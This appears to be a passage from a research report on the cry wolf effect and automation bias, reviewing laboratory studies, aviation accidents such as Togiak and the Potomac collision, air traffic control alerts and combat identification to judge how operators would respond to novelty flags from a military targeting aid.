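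This checking took time from the other task. In the three groups with PPVs of 50% and below, students completed an average of 60.5 supply orders, compared with 74.7 when no check was possible. Lengthening the check to 14 seconds, close to the 15 seconds assumed in the running example, reduced checking only slightly.

The third task had a much larger effect. Students at a PPV of 10% now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. Those at a PPV of 30% still checked more often than they did anything else. The running example's PPV of 16% falls between these, so whether flags get checked could depend on the operator's other work.

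The laboratory check was more conclusive than most checks available to a military operator. A second look at a vehicle under snow, for example, may be as ambiguous as the first. Operators have less reason to make a less conclusive check, so these results probably show the most that cross-checking can do.

### When false alarms make people doubt the silence

Meyer's reasoning implies that false alarms should not affect reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge went out of range in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that was always right. A third had an aid that caught every out-of-range reading but also raised an alarm in 80% of the trials where the gauge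 stayed in range, which gives a PPV of 56%. The last group's aid never raised a false alarm but missed 80% of the out-of-range readings.

The false alarms slowed people down. After a true alarm, students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to report the failure, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid and 0.91 seconds for those with no aid. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid still agreed with 93% of true alarms, so in this experiment the cry wolf effect was mainly a delay while they checked the gauge. Students with the miss-prone aid took 0.37 seconds, so misses did not cause a similar delay.

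The false alarms also affected how students behaved when the aid was silent. Before any alarm had sounded in a trial, students with the false-alarm-prone aid steered worse than those with the perfect aid, although both aids caught every failure. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students who steered worse kept looking at the gauge when they didn't need to. These students still accepted 92% of correct silences, compared with 93% for the perfect aid, so their loss of reliance affected their attention to steering rather than their decisions about the gauge. That loss of attention still matters for an operator who has to steer a drone or answer a radio.

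Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons for this spillover. Frequent alarms may be distracting. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may damage trust in the whole aid. Or people may watch the gauge during silence to be ready for the next alarm. But that should have made them faster, and they were slower.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested whether this asymmetry arises because false alarms are easier to notice than misses. They asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green cue before each image. After every image, they told the students whether they had been right, which made misses as easy to notice as false alarms. Raising the NPV from 75 to 95% did not change compliance, but raising the PPV by the same amount produced reliance, which was absent at 75%. The asymmetry therefore persisted, contrary to the simple version of the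 noticeability explanation.

A fear of missing something may be a better explanation. In Wiczorek and Meyer's *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, 72 students did a similar task and could give up two points for a second look. Half were told they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and half that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. When the aid was prone to false alarms, the cancer group often took a second look after both alarms and silences, while the tissue group did so far less often. Both groups also rechecked silences more than alarms when the two were equally trustworthy. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test of whether the asymmetry depends on both the aid and the level of risk was not statistically significant.

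Manzey and colleagues found no sign of the asymmetry in the version without a check. Students trusted the green light whenever its NPV was 86% or more, even if most red lights were false. But the groups with the lowest PPVs also had the highest NPVs, so the design was poorly suited to finding a spillover. On balance, the evidence favours a real effect, which is probably stronger when a miss seems dangerous, as it does in combat.

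### Student pilots and a more sensitive traffic alert

Dixon and colleagues added false alarms to an aid that already caught everything, so the students using it got no better detection in return. With a real detector, a threshold that produces more false alarms usually also produces fewer misses.

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, studied the tradeoff between false alarms and misses with two groups of 12 student pilots. The pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying while watching a display of nearby aircraft, and an alert warned them of any aircraft on course to pass within three miles. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and about half were real conflicts. In 80 encounters, the alert made ten false alarms and ten misses at the less sensitive setting, and 16 false alarms and four misses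 at the more sensitive one.

Wickens and Colcombe found only a small cry wolf effect among pilots. Those with the more sensitive alert responded about a second later when the tracking task was easy, but response times did not reliably differ overall. These pilots were much better at telling conflicts from safe passes, and their tracking error was about 11% lower, probably because they could look away from the traffic display while the alert was silent. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain why the pilots judged conflicts so much better. The more sensitive alert was itself slightly better at separating conflicts from safe passes, but they doubt that this accounts for so large a gain.

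They recommend a sensitive setting but warn against extending the result to systems where rare events push the PPV well below 50%. Their more sensitive alert had a PPV of 70%, so a novelty detector with a PPV of 16% is far outside the range they tested. Their results count against making a detector less sensitive merely because some of its flags are false, but they don't support a setting at which most flags are false.

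### Airport screeners and the alarms they dismissed

A study of 122 airport security screeners is useful because students have little at stake and no professional habits. CASRA, an airport-screening research centre, showed the screeners simulated X-ray images of cabin bags. An automatic system drew red frames around possible explosives, and the screeners decided whether each bag held a threat. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021) compares three versions of the system.

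| Simulated system | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | PPV | Alarms that screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to equipment then in use | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Set for fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |

The share of alarms that screeners acted on was close to the PPV in every case. This is consistent with probability matching but also with accurate judgment, since a screener who judged every bag perfectly would act on 30% of alarms when 30% are true. With the system that flagged 20% of harmless bags, screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which are hard to recognize because they lack wires and a detonator and often look like a harmless organic mass. On those targets, the screener and the system together did worse than the system would have done alone.

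CASRA calls this a strong cry wolf effect. Some of it may be honest misjudgement, since a screener can look carefully at a harmless-looking lump and still clear it. The screeners acted on true alarms more often than on false ones, so they were not dismissing alarms at random. They also found 79 to 88% of complete bombs, whose parts they knew how to recognise, even when the system flagged only 21%.

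A novelty flag is more like the alarm on a bare explosive. The detector raises it when an object is unlike the training data, and the operator may find such an object hard to identify too. If the operator clears the flag because the object looks like an ordinary truck, the second look has added little protection. People caught nearly everything in the plant simulation, where they had a check that was always right, but the screeners had to judge by eye and dismissed many true alarms.

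The alarms in this study were also more often correct than those at a real checkpoint. CASRA estimates that 1 to 2% of images at checkpoints contain explosives, nearly all of them simulated for training or tests. At that rate, a system that flags 86% of explosives and 20% of harmless bags has a PPV of only 4 to 8%. CASRA advises that when the PPV is below 50%, screeners should have clear instructions to send every flagged bag for a further search. Screeners then cannot dismiss an alarm on their own judgment, but the rule is practical only if the second search can handle that many bags.

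### Pooled results and the 70% rule

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 35 comparisons from 16 studies and estimated that an aid must be 70% reliable before it helps, with a 95% confidence interval of 63 to 77%. Reliability here means the share of all cases, with or without an alarm, that the aid gets right. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration with stricter methods. They pooled 34 comparisons from 12 studies and got a similar figure of 65%, but with a wider interval of 39 to 72%.

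This figure is of little use for a novelty detector, because when novel objects are rare, reliability mostly measures how often the detector correctly raises no flag. The detector in the running example is right about 95% of objects, far above the break-even point, yet 84% of its flags are false. A detector that never raised a flag would be right 99% of the time.

The PPV would be a more useful guide, but Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between the PPV and how much an aid helped people. More false alarms were weakly linked to worse performance, but the link reversed when they removed four extreme results. The pooled data therefore cannot be used to set a minimum PPV, though they do not show that the PPV is unimportant. The studies covered driving, flying, baggage screening and artificial search tasks, and measured how well people performed with the aid rather than whether they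 responded to its alarms.

In the listed studies, the aid helped at least slightly whenever participants had only one task, even in a visual search study where the aid's PPV was just 23%. The only clear harm came from two studies in which people had several tasks at once, one of which was the published version of the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. This is thin evidence because the same research group ran both studies, but it agrees with what happened when Manzey and colleagues added a third task. An imaging analyst at a desk may therefore cope with flags that would overwhelm an air defence crew.

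### Short sessions and frequent faults

In most of these experiments, a real problem occurred at least every few minutes. The gauge that Dixon and colleagues used failed about once a minute, and the student pilots faced a real conflict about every 20 seconds. In the plant group with the fewest bad containers, one arrived every two to three minutes, which is close to the running example, where a true flag appears about every three minutes. Real events are much rarer in a quiet sector where one object in a thousand is novel, and rarer still on a missile watch where nothing happens for months. People who almost never see a true alert have less reason to keep responding, so the cry wolf effect may be stronger in such places than in these experiments.

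The plant students also knew exactly how accurate their alarms were. Operators of a targeting aid seldom get that information, so they may have to judge the detector from rumour, a few memorable cases and the developer's promises.

The sessions were short too. The plant students spent well under an hour on the test blocks, and the student pilots came for two days. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, divided a tracking and threat detection task into four quarters and found that their 41 participants complied with and relied on an imperfect aid more as they gained experience with it. A response rate from the first hour of a trial may therefore be lower than the later rate. These experiments were too short to show whether the rate would keep rising over a six-month deployment or fall as false alarms piled up.

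### Distrust, saved effort or lack of time

An operator may ignore alerts out of distrust, after seeing so many false ones that the next seems false too. The operator may also have concluded that checking alerts isn't worth the effort, or may want to check them but not have time. The log looks the same in all three cases, but whether a more accurate detector will help depends on the reason.

The best sign of distrust comes from the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, in which false alarms also affected how students responded when the aid was silent. The students kept watching the gauge during silence, even though the aid never missed a failure, and did worse on their other task as a result. This suggests distrust because students who were only saving effort would have looked away from the gauge.

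The evidence for saved effort comes from Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*. They asked 56 people in the plant simulation to estimate how accurate the alarms were and to rate their trust in them. The more accurate people thought the alarms were, the more often they responded, and trust did not explain the link. Trust ratings were lowest at a PPV of 50%, and higher when nearly all alarms were false. People seem to have rated how predictable the alarms were, so the trust ratings may be a poor measure of distrust. The participants match those in the simplest experiment by Manzey and colleagues in number, sex and average age, so this is almost certainly a second analysis of the same data. Wiczorek and Manzey acknowledge that other researchers have found a close relationship between trust and responses to alarms.

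Lack of time cannot explain those results. The plant system raised about 42 alarms per 100 containers at a PPV of 10% and about 73 at a PPV of 90%, so the students who answered the largest share of alarms also had the most to answer. Time clearly mattered when people had a third task, because they ignored alarms that people without it had checked. The explanations can combine, since a busy person has more reason to save effort and may use the PPV to decide what to skip.

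They diverge when the detector improves. Suppose engineers cut the false alarm rate in the running example from 5% to 1% without losing any true flags. The PPV would rise to 49%, and checking time would fall by two-thirds.

If the problem is distrust, little will change at first, because operators will have to see for themselves that flags are now more often right. That could take days when true flags are rare. If operators never learn which flags were right, their trust may not recover.

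An operator who ignores flags to save effort should start checking them as soon as the new PPV is known, but only if it is high enough to make checking worthwhile. For someone who thinks a missed novelty is twice as bad as a wasted check, the PPV must be above 33%, so they would start to comply at 49%. Someone who thinks the two are equally bad would still ignore flags at 49%, because they need a PPV above 50%.

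If the problem is time, responses should improve at once, even if nobody tells the operator about the new detector, because the operator gets back 20 minutes of each hour. A higher PPV would not help by itself. In the earlier snowfall example, every flag is true, but there are far too many to check.

A simulator trial could separate these cases. Deleting two-thirds of all flags at random would leave the PPV unchanged, so if operators responded better to the remaining flags, that would suggest they had lacked time. Researchers could also give two groups the same improved detector and tell only one group its new PPV. This would show whether operators respond to the figure itself or have to learn from experience.

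## False warnings in cockpits and air traffic control

Participants in the laboratory studies used their alarms for a few hours or days and risked only a low score. Pilots and air traffic controllers work with nuisance warnings for years, and dismissing a true one can kill people. In several crashes, pilots had silenced the warning that might have saved them. Data from control rooms are more encouraging and suggest that skilled people can cope with many useless alerts if they have another way to spot danger.

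### How a terrain warning works

A terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) alerts pilots who are in danger of flying into the ground. Frantz explains in *Hageland Aviation Cessna 208B Grand Caravan*, a presentation for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), that the system gets the aircraft's position from GPS and the height of the ground ahead from a terrain database. It compares that height with the aircraft's altitude and, if the difference is too small, gives a caution or a warning with both a sound and a light. On the system Frantz describes, alerts in cruise begin when the terrain ahead is within 700 feet (about 210 metres) of the aircraft's altitude.

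This comparison uses stored heights rather than a sensor pointed at the mountain, so an error in the position or the database can cause a false alert or a missed one. The computer also has no information about what the pilot can see, so a pilot who passes low over a hill in clear daylight gets the same alert as one heading for the hill in cloud.

TAWS and novelty detectors both compare their input with stored data. TAWS alerts the crew when the aircraft is too close to something in its terrain database, whereas the detector that Rainey and colleagues tested flags an image that is too different from everything in its reference set. TAWS therefore gives no warning about a mountain missing from its database, but the detector should flag a vehicle missing from its reference set.

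### The Togiak crash

On 2 October 2016, a Cessna 208B operated by the Alaskan airline Hageland Aviation left the village of Quinhagak for Togiak with two pilots and a passenger. The NTSB's *Collision with Terrain* (2018) reconstructs the flight. The crew flew under visual flight rules, so they had to avoid terrain by sight. Hageland's pilots could legally fly as low as 500 feet above the ground on such flights, but their terrain alerts began at 700 feet. A pilot flying legally between those heights, away from airports, could expect an almost constant alarm.

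The aircraft took off at 11:33 and cruised at about 1,000 feet above sea level, which put it 500 to 700 feet above the ground. On the previous leg, over the same route in the opposite direction, it had flown at 4,500 feet. Its tracking device sent its last position at 11:53. In the next four minutes the aircraft climbed towards a ridge and probably entered cloud. It hit the ridge at about 2,300 feet, roughly 200 feet below the nearby peak, and all three people on board died.

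Investigators fed an estimate of the flight path into a simulation of the warning system, which gave continuous alerts for most of the flight. The cockpit had a switch that inhibited every sound and light from the system, and the NTSB concluded that the crew had probably used it for most or all of the journey. The NTSB had to infer this because the aircraft carried no recorder that could have captured the switch's position, but the inference is plausible because Frantz reports that Hageland's pilots routinely inhibited nuisance alerts when flying low. A second company crew left Quinhagak two minutes later with its alerts inhibited, saw the weather ahead, turned south over lower ground and landed safely.

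Silencing the alerts was not enough to cause a crash, as that second flight shows. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's decision to continue into worsening visibility and their failure to escape at once after entering cloud. It lists Hageland's tolerance of crews routinely silencing the alerts as a contributing factor.

Most of the alerts on this flight would have been nuisance alerts rather than false ones. The ground was within 700 feet, and the pilots knew it. A more accurate terrain database would not have prevented these alerts, because they occurred when the threshold did not suit the way the company flew.

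Leaving the alerts on might not have saved the flight. After 20 minutes of nearly continuous alerts, the crew would have had to notice that the ones for the ridge were different. The system's separate cautions and warnings might have helped them do so, but Frantz notes that frequent nuisance alerts can make pilots take valid ones less seriously. At the height they had chosen, the pilots had to accept either constant alerts or no protection. Flying higher would have avoided the problem, and they could have made the flight under instrument rules. A pilot on the second aircraft told investigators that visual flight was easier on that route because timely clearances were hard to get.

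The switch's design added to the danger because one push turned the alerts off until a pilot pushed it again. A pilot who silenced them over open ground in good weather had to remember to restore them before the weather worsened. The NTSB cites research showing that people forget such delayed tasks when they are busy or interrupted, or when nothing reminds them. Hageland gave its pilots no guidance on when to turn the alerts back on. Its training simulator had no terrain warning system, so pilots could not practise responding to alerts.

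An operator who mutes novelty flags during a snowfall faces the same difficulty. The operator needs the flags again when an unfamiliar vehicle appears, but the muted system gives no sign that the vehicle is there.

### Ketchikan, the NTSB's recommendations and the FAA's response

A similar fatal crash had preceded Togiak in June 2015, when a de Havilland DHC-3 operated by Promech Air flew into terrain at Ketchikan, Alaska. After that crash and others, the NTSB asked the FAA to extend its requirements for terrain-avoidance training from commercial helicopters to small commercial aeroplanes. Because the NTSB had also investigated several fatal crashes in which terrain alerts were off, it asked the FAA for ways to provide effective warnings, with fewer nuisance alerts, to single-engine commercial aircraft that often fly below the alert threshold.

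After Togiak, the NTSB argued that a safer design for the switch would prevent the alerts from staying off indefinitely if the pilot forgot about them. It also asked the FAA to work with companies that fly low in mountains, so that their managers and pilots would understand the risks of distraction from continuous nuisance alerts and complacency from routinely inhibiting them.

The FAA answered the request about awareness in March 2023, more than six years after the crash, with a two-page notice that has no legal force, *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS) Nuisance Alerts*. In it, the FAA acknowledges that some aircraft hit terrain they might have avoided had the alerts been on, and advises operators to check that their training covers the inhibit switch. The notice does not change the switch or the 200-foot gap between the legal minimum height and the alert threshold. Pilots therefore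 still have the same reason to silence the alerts, although training may persuade them to restore the alerts sooner.

### Mount Salak and the suspected database error

At Togiak, the crew had probably silenced the alerts long before they needed them. Near Mount Salak in Indonesia, a captain heard a true warning, decided it was wrong and switched the system off.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee describes the accident in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012). On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet, a Russian airliner, left Jakarta on a demonstration flight with 45 people on board. The crew climbed to 10,000 feet, then asked to descend to 6,000 feet and circle to the right, and the controller approved both requests. Their charts did not show the nearby terrain. A potential customer's representative was sitting in the cockpit, and a long conversation unrelated to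 the flight distracted the crew. The captain stopped turning, and the crew unintentionally flew out of the circle.

The first terrain warning came 38 seconds before impact. The system called "Terrain ahead, pull up" once and "Avoid terrain" six times. The captain assumed the database was at fault and inhibited the system. The aircraft hit a ridge at about 6,000 feet, killing everyone on board. A later simulation showed that the crew could still have avoided the mountain by acting up to 24 seconds after the first warning, which left time to look at the terrain display or ask each other a question.

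This is the closest cockpit parallel to dismissing a novelty flag. The captain's mental picture of the surroundings contained no mountain, so the captain attributed the warning to a fault in the machine's stored data. An operator who is sure that a vehicle is an ordinary truck may similarly attribute a novelty flag to snow or an odd camera angle.

The parallel is limited because a novelty flag is meant to reveal gaps in the stored data. An operator who thinks "the training data probably don't cover this" has understood the flag correctly, but would be wrong to treat the gap as harmless and accept the label anyway.

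The NTSC report concludes that the crew at Mount Salak disregarded the warning because they did not know about the mountains. The report does not list earlier false warnings as a contributing factor, so the crash is not evidence of a cry wolf effect. A strong belief about the surroundings was apparently enough to make the crew dismiss the warning. Lowering a novelty detector's false alarm rate would therefore not necessarily prevent such dismissals. An operator can reject a flag from a detector with an excellent record if it conflicts with what everyone in the room expects to see.

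The captain did not need to know whether the database was right. By the comparison in the previous section, if hitting a mountain is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary climb, the pilot should climb whenever the chance of a real mountain is above 0.01%. Pilots can therefore follow one rule, to climb first and check the database later, but no single response suits every novelty flag.

The captain did not get a second warning from the ground either. Jakarta's radar had no working low-altitude alert for the area around Mount Salak, so the controller saw no sign of danger before the aircraft disappeared from the screen.

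### How many controller alerts are useless

Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert on their radar displays when software predicts that two aircraft will soon come closer than the rules allow, and a minimum safe altitude warning when an aircraft is, or soon will be, too low. In 2006, after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna, senior FAA managers asked for a study of how controllers respond to these alerts. The NTSB had identified 11 accidents between 2002 and 2006 in which controllers did not notice an alert or did not act on it properly.

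Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, matched radar data with voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings. The alerts came from five en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, and 17 terminal facilities, which handle them near airports. The last column shows their estimate of how many alerts were nuisances, given as a range across both kinds of facility.

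| Alert | No response, en route | No response, terminal | Estimated nuisance alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert | 62% | 44% | 81–87% |
| Minimum safe altitude warning | 91% | 61% | 87–97% |

The nuisance estimates are much higher than most of the no-response rates because controllers had often already dealt with the problem. When they responded to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. Adding these cases to the unanswered alerts gives 62% + 0.67 × 38%, or about 87%, for en route centres and about 82% for terminal facilities, so the researchers probably calculated their range this way.

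A year later, the same three researchers published lower figures in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008). They counted conflict alerts as unnecessary if they got no response, which was 62% of alerts en route and 44% in terminal areas. The earlier figures also include alerts for conflicts that the controller was already resolving. Such alerts are equivalent to nuisance flags, so the earlier figures are the better match here.

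Both estimates are based on what the controller did, so an alert would count as a nuisance even if the controller overlooked a real conflict and the aircraft missed each other by luck. Such cases were probably rare, because Allendoerfer and colleagues found that none of the unanswered alerts involved an operational error, such as a loss of the required separation.

*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports on 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, giving a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6%. Controllers got less than one alert a day on average, so the alerts probably took up very little of their time. Operators can therefore have plenty of time to check each alert even when nearly all of them are false.

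### The field study that found no cry wolf effect

One would expect so many useless alerts to slow controllers' responses to the true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, using radar tracks from five facilities. For each of 497 conflict alerts, they recorded whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long the change took and whether the aircraft lost separation. Of these alerts, 47% were false. The journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), reports 495 alerts, of which 45% were false.

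Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missing or delayed responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the cry wolf effect appeared to be absent. They found that controllers often responded before the alert, as Allendoerfer and colleagues had found. The two studies are not entirely independent, because Wickens commented on the FAA team's data analysis.

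This is the best field evidence against the view that false alerts inevitably lead people to neglect true ones, because it comes from professionals doing their normal work with real aircraft. But 47% of the alerts were false, so about half were true, compared with 16% in the running example. Also, a comparison of only five facilities can detect only a fairly strong relationship, and it would not have shown an effect if false alerts had slowed controllers equally at all five.

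A more important limitation is that the study shows only that false alerts did not harm the handling of conflicts, not that controllers still paid attention to the alerts. A controller who notices a conflict and turns an aircraft before the alert would get the same good result with the alert switched off. Controllers may have largely ignored the alerts, with little harm as long as they saw the conflicts themselves. The alert matters most on the rare occasion when the controller has missed something, as in the 11 accidents that the NTSB identified, and a sample of about 500 alerts may contain very few such cases.

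### Whether the operator has an independent view

The result therefore applies to novelty flags only if operators can spot a wrong label without the flag. A controller can see both aircraft on the radar long before the alert and hears from the pilots what they intend to do. Someone using a targeting aid may have much less information.

An image analyst with a sharp picture is in the position most like the air traffic controller's. Nobody needs to know what was in the training data to see that a bus is not a small car. In the Maven figures quoted earlier, soldiers identified tanks far more reliably than the software did. A flag is mainly a reminder for these analysts, so false flags may waste their time without making them much more likely to accept a wrong label.

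An analyst can check the algorithm's label independently only by looking at the picture, which an officer who accepts suggestions in rapid succession is not doing. A person who sees the label first may also look for features that fit it. Controllers usually have minutes to notice a conflict, but a novelty flag appears together with the label, so an operator who wants to judge the object before seeing the flag must identify it before reading the aid's answer.

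An air defence operator often has no image of the object being tracked, only a symbol on a screen with a speed, height and heading. The operator can check whether these fit the classifier's label, but many aircraft and missiles have overlapping speeds and heights, so the check may be inconclusive. If the classifier has mislabelled an unfamiliar aircraft, the novelty detector's flag may be the only sign of the error, and an operator who has learned to ignore flags could miss it.

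The quality of the operator's view can also change during a mission. The Togiak pilots had an excellent independent view while they could see the ground, so the alerts were a nuisance. They probably lost that view when they entered cloud. An analyst may judge labels well at noon but poorly at dusk, when the infrared picture shows only warm shapes. The flags then become more important, but the analyst may have learned to disregard them after a whole day of nuisance flags.

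A unit could test this independent view by hiding the aid's labels for a sample of objects and asking operators to identify them. If operators do well, including on the objects the aid gets wrong, the unit can probably tolerate a low PPV as long as there is time for the checks. If they do badly, the reassuring result from air traffic control does not apply to them.

### The conflict alert before the Washington collision

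On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, just short of a runway at Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) examines the controller's conflict alert and the jet's collision warning system.

*The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), a statement to the US Senate by the NTSB's chairwoman, reports that one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, with 12 aircraft on frequency about 90 seconds before the collision.

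| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2 minutes | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet. Their instructor pilot reports seeing it, and the controller lets them keep clear of it by sight. |
| 26 seconds | The conflict alert sounds in the tower while the controller is talking to another helicopter. |
| 20 seconds | The controller asks the Black Hawk crew whether they have the jet in sight. |
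| 17 seconds | The controller tells them to pass behind the jet, but a microphone in the helicopter blocks part of the message. |

The instructor pilot again reported seeing the aircraft, and the controller again approved separation by sight. The NTSB concluded that the instructor was probably looking at a different aircraft. It also found that the controller should have issued a safety alert, which gives the other aircraft's position and tells the pilot to turn, climb or descend immediately. Either crew could then have avoided the collision.

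Nuisance alerts were common in this tower. Replayed radar data for the last 18 minutes contained five separate conflict alerts, or about 17 an hour. Controllers told investigators that they often got alerts for aircraft on diverging paths, and that an alert could continue after they had dealt with the conflict. The NTSB cites the 81 to 87% estimate by Allendoerfer and colleagues and warns that high nuisance rates may desensitise controllers. Wilson's (2026) presentation to the NTSB's board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, calls desensitisation "a concern" at the airport.

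Neither says that nuisance alerts had desensitised this controller, and the timing gives little support for the idea. According to Homendy, the controller responded about six seconds after the alert began and spent part of that time finishing the exchange with the other helicopter. It is also unclear how much the alert contributed to the response, because the controller recalled noticing the conflict during a visual scan.

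The controller responded quickly but too weakly, which the NTSB attributes to workload and expectation. A short question takes less thought than a full safety alert, and the controller expected the helicopter to keep clear because its crew had said they could see the jet. Years of alerts that came to nothing might also have made a question seem sufficient, but the investigation found no evidence to separate this influence from the others. The equivalent for an operator with a novelty flag would be to ask a colleague "Are you sure that's a tank?" and accept a quick yes, which adds no new information if the colleague is looking at the wrong object.

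The alert did not help the controller judge how serious the conflict was. Three different algorithms can trigger it, all with the same display and sound. Allendoerfer and colleagues had recommended making alerts more conspicuous as a situation becomes more urgent. They had also proposed a snooze function that brings back a suppressed alert if the danger grows, much like what the NTSB later wanted for terrain warnings. More than 17 years after that study, a conflict alert in Washington looked and sounded the same whether two aircraft were about to collide or flying apart. The NTSB asked the FAA to make conflict alerts reflect the severity of the conflict.

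The collision is firmer evidence of the harm that suppressing alerts by design can do. The jet's collision avoidance system, TCAS, can issue a traffic advisory, which warns pilots that another aircraft is near, or a resolution advisory, which instructs them to climb or descend. The pilots got a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but they had been trained not to manoeuvre on that alone. No resolution advisory followed, because TCAS suppresses them below 900 feet during descent. Its designers chose that limit partly to prevent nuisance advisories, given the technology they had. The NTSB thinks the crew would probably have obeyed a resolution advisory, which might have prevented the collision.

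In simulations of the same encounter with a newer system, allowing resolution advisories down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90%. With the existing limits, the newer system would also have issued no advisory at the critical moment. The NTSB has asked the FAA to study whether the limits can be lowered safely. The simulations covered only one encounter, so they do not show how many unnecessary advisories a lower limit would cause on ordinary landings. That number matters because pilots must respond promptly to a resolution advisory, even when it conflicts with the controller's instructions, and an unnecessary one close to the ground could itself be dangerous.

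## Automation bias and experiments with target recognition aids

An operator who dismisses novelty flags may still accept the aid's labels for hours without looking closely at the pictures, a habit called automation bias. A busy operator can show both automation bias and the cry wolf effect within the same minute, although they look like opposites.

### Errors of commission and omission

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias as a mental shortcut that leads to two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission when they miss something because the machine did not report it.

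Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, found two kinds of error in a simulated flight task. Participants with a computer aid that was usually right missed events when the aid failed to announce them, and they did worse at monitoring than participants without one. They also followed wrong advice from the aid that contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct.

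Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and traced both errors largely to attention. People handling several tasks check the raw data behind an automated task less often, and those who do look may not take in what they see. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

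An operator using a targeting aid can make errors of both commission and omission. Suppose the classifier labels a bus as a tank. If the novelty detector flags the bus and the operator accepts the label anyway, the operator makes an error of commission. If the detector does not flag the bus and the operator therefore does not look, the operator also makes an error of omission. If the software never draws a box around a bus, an operator who looks only at boxes will miss it, however accurate the labels and flags are.

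Unflagged wrong labels can far outnumber flagged ones. At the error rates that Rainey and colleagues measured on real radar images, 151 to 452 of the 1,882 unflagged objects an hour in the running example would have wrong labels, compared with four to nine among the true flags. Their classifier was trained only on simulated images, so a better-trained one should do much better. But even if it mislabelled 1% of unflagged objects, the operator would get about 19 wrong labels an hour from them.

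### Why an operator ignores the flag and accepts the label

If accepting a label takes one second and identifying an object without one takes ten, an operator who sees 2,000 objects an hour would need more than five and a half hours to identify each hour's objects by eye. The operator therefore cannot do without labels at this pace. Accepting all 2,000 labels would take 33 minutes, and checking every flag would add 29.5, for a total of 63 minutes. An operator with no other duties would have to skip about a dozen flags an hour, and one who also answers a radio would have to skip many more.

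Experience can reinforce an operator's habits of skipping flags and accepting labels, because doing either usually causes no harm and the operator seldom learns when it does.

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), Dzindolet and colleagues measured both misuse of an aid (relying on it too much) and disuse (relying on it too little) in the same experiment. They showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. Students worked alone or with an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60% of the time. The probability of misuse was 0.27, and the probability of disuse was 0.13. Misuse was more common than disuse at all three levels of accuracy.

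These figures are probably rates per opportunity, and if so, the error with the higher rate can still happen less often. An aid that is right 90% of the time gives a user nine chances to reject good advice for every chance to accept bad advice. At the average rates, a student would reject good advice about 12 times in 100 slides and accept bad advice about three times. An organisation that counts only the accepted errors could therefore overlook a larger number of good answers that its operators rejected. Which type of error does more damage overall also depends on the consequences of each.

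### How people treat an "unknown" reply

Some combat identification equipment produces a result that resembles a novelty flag. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of Canadian defence research, describes an infantry system with a laser unit on the rifle and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet. A soldier aims at someone and sends a query, and an answer from the transponder identifies the target as a friend. Without an answer, the target is "unknown" and may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is not working.

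The likelihood that an "unknown" reply indicates an enemy depends on who is in the area. Suppose that one friendly transponder in ten fails to answer, enemies never answer and there are no civilians. If half the people a soldier aims at are friends, 91% of "unknown" replies are for enemies. If 95% are friends, only 34% are. The PPV of novelty flags is calculated in the same way.

Three researchers, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, developed a way to measure whether people give such a reply the right weight. It uses signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell enemies from friends (sensitivity) from how readily the person shoots (response bias). Let L be the number of times more likely the target's appearance is for an enemy than for a friend. A soldier who wants the best average result should shoot when

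L > (P(friend) / P(enemy)) × (cost of shooting a friend / cost of sparing an enemy),

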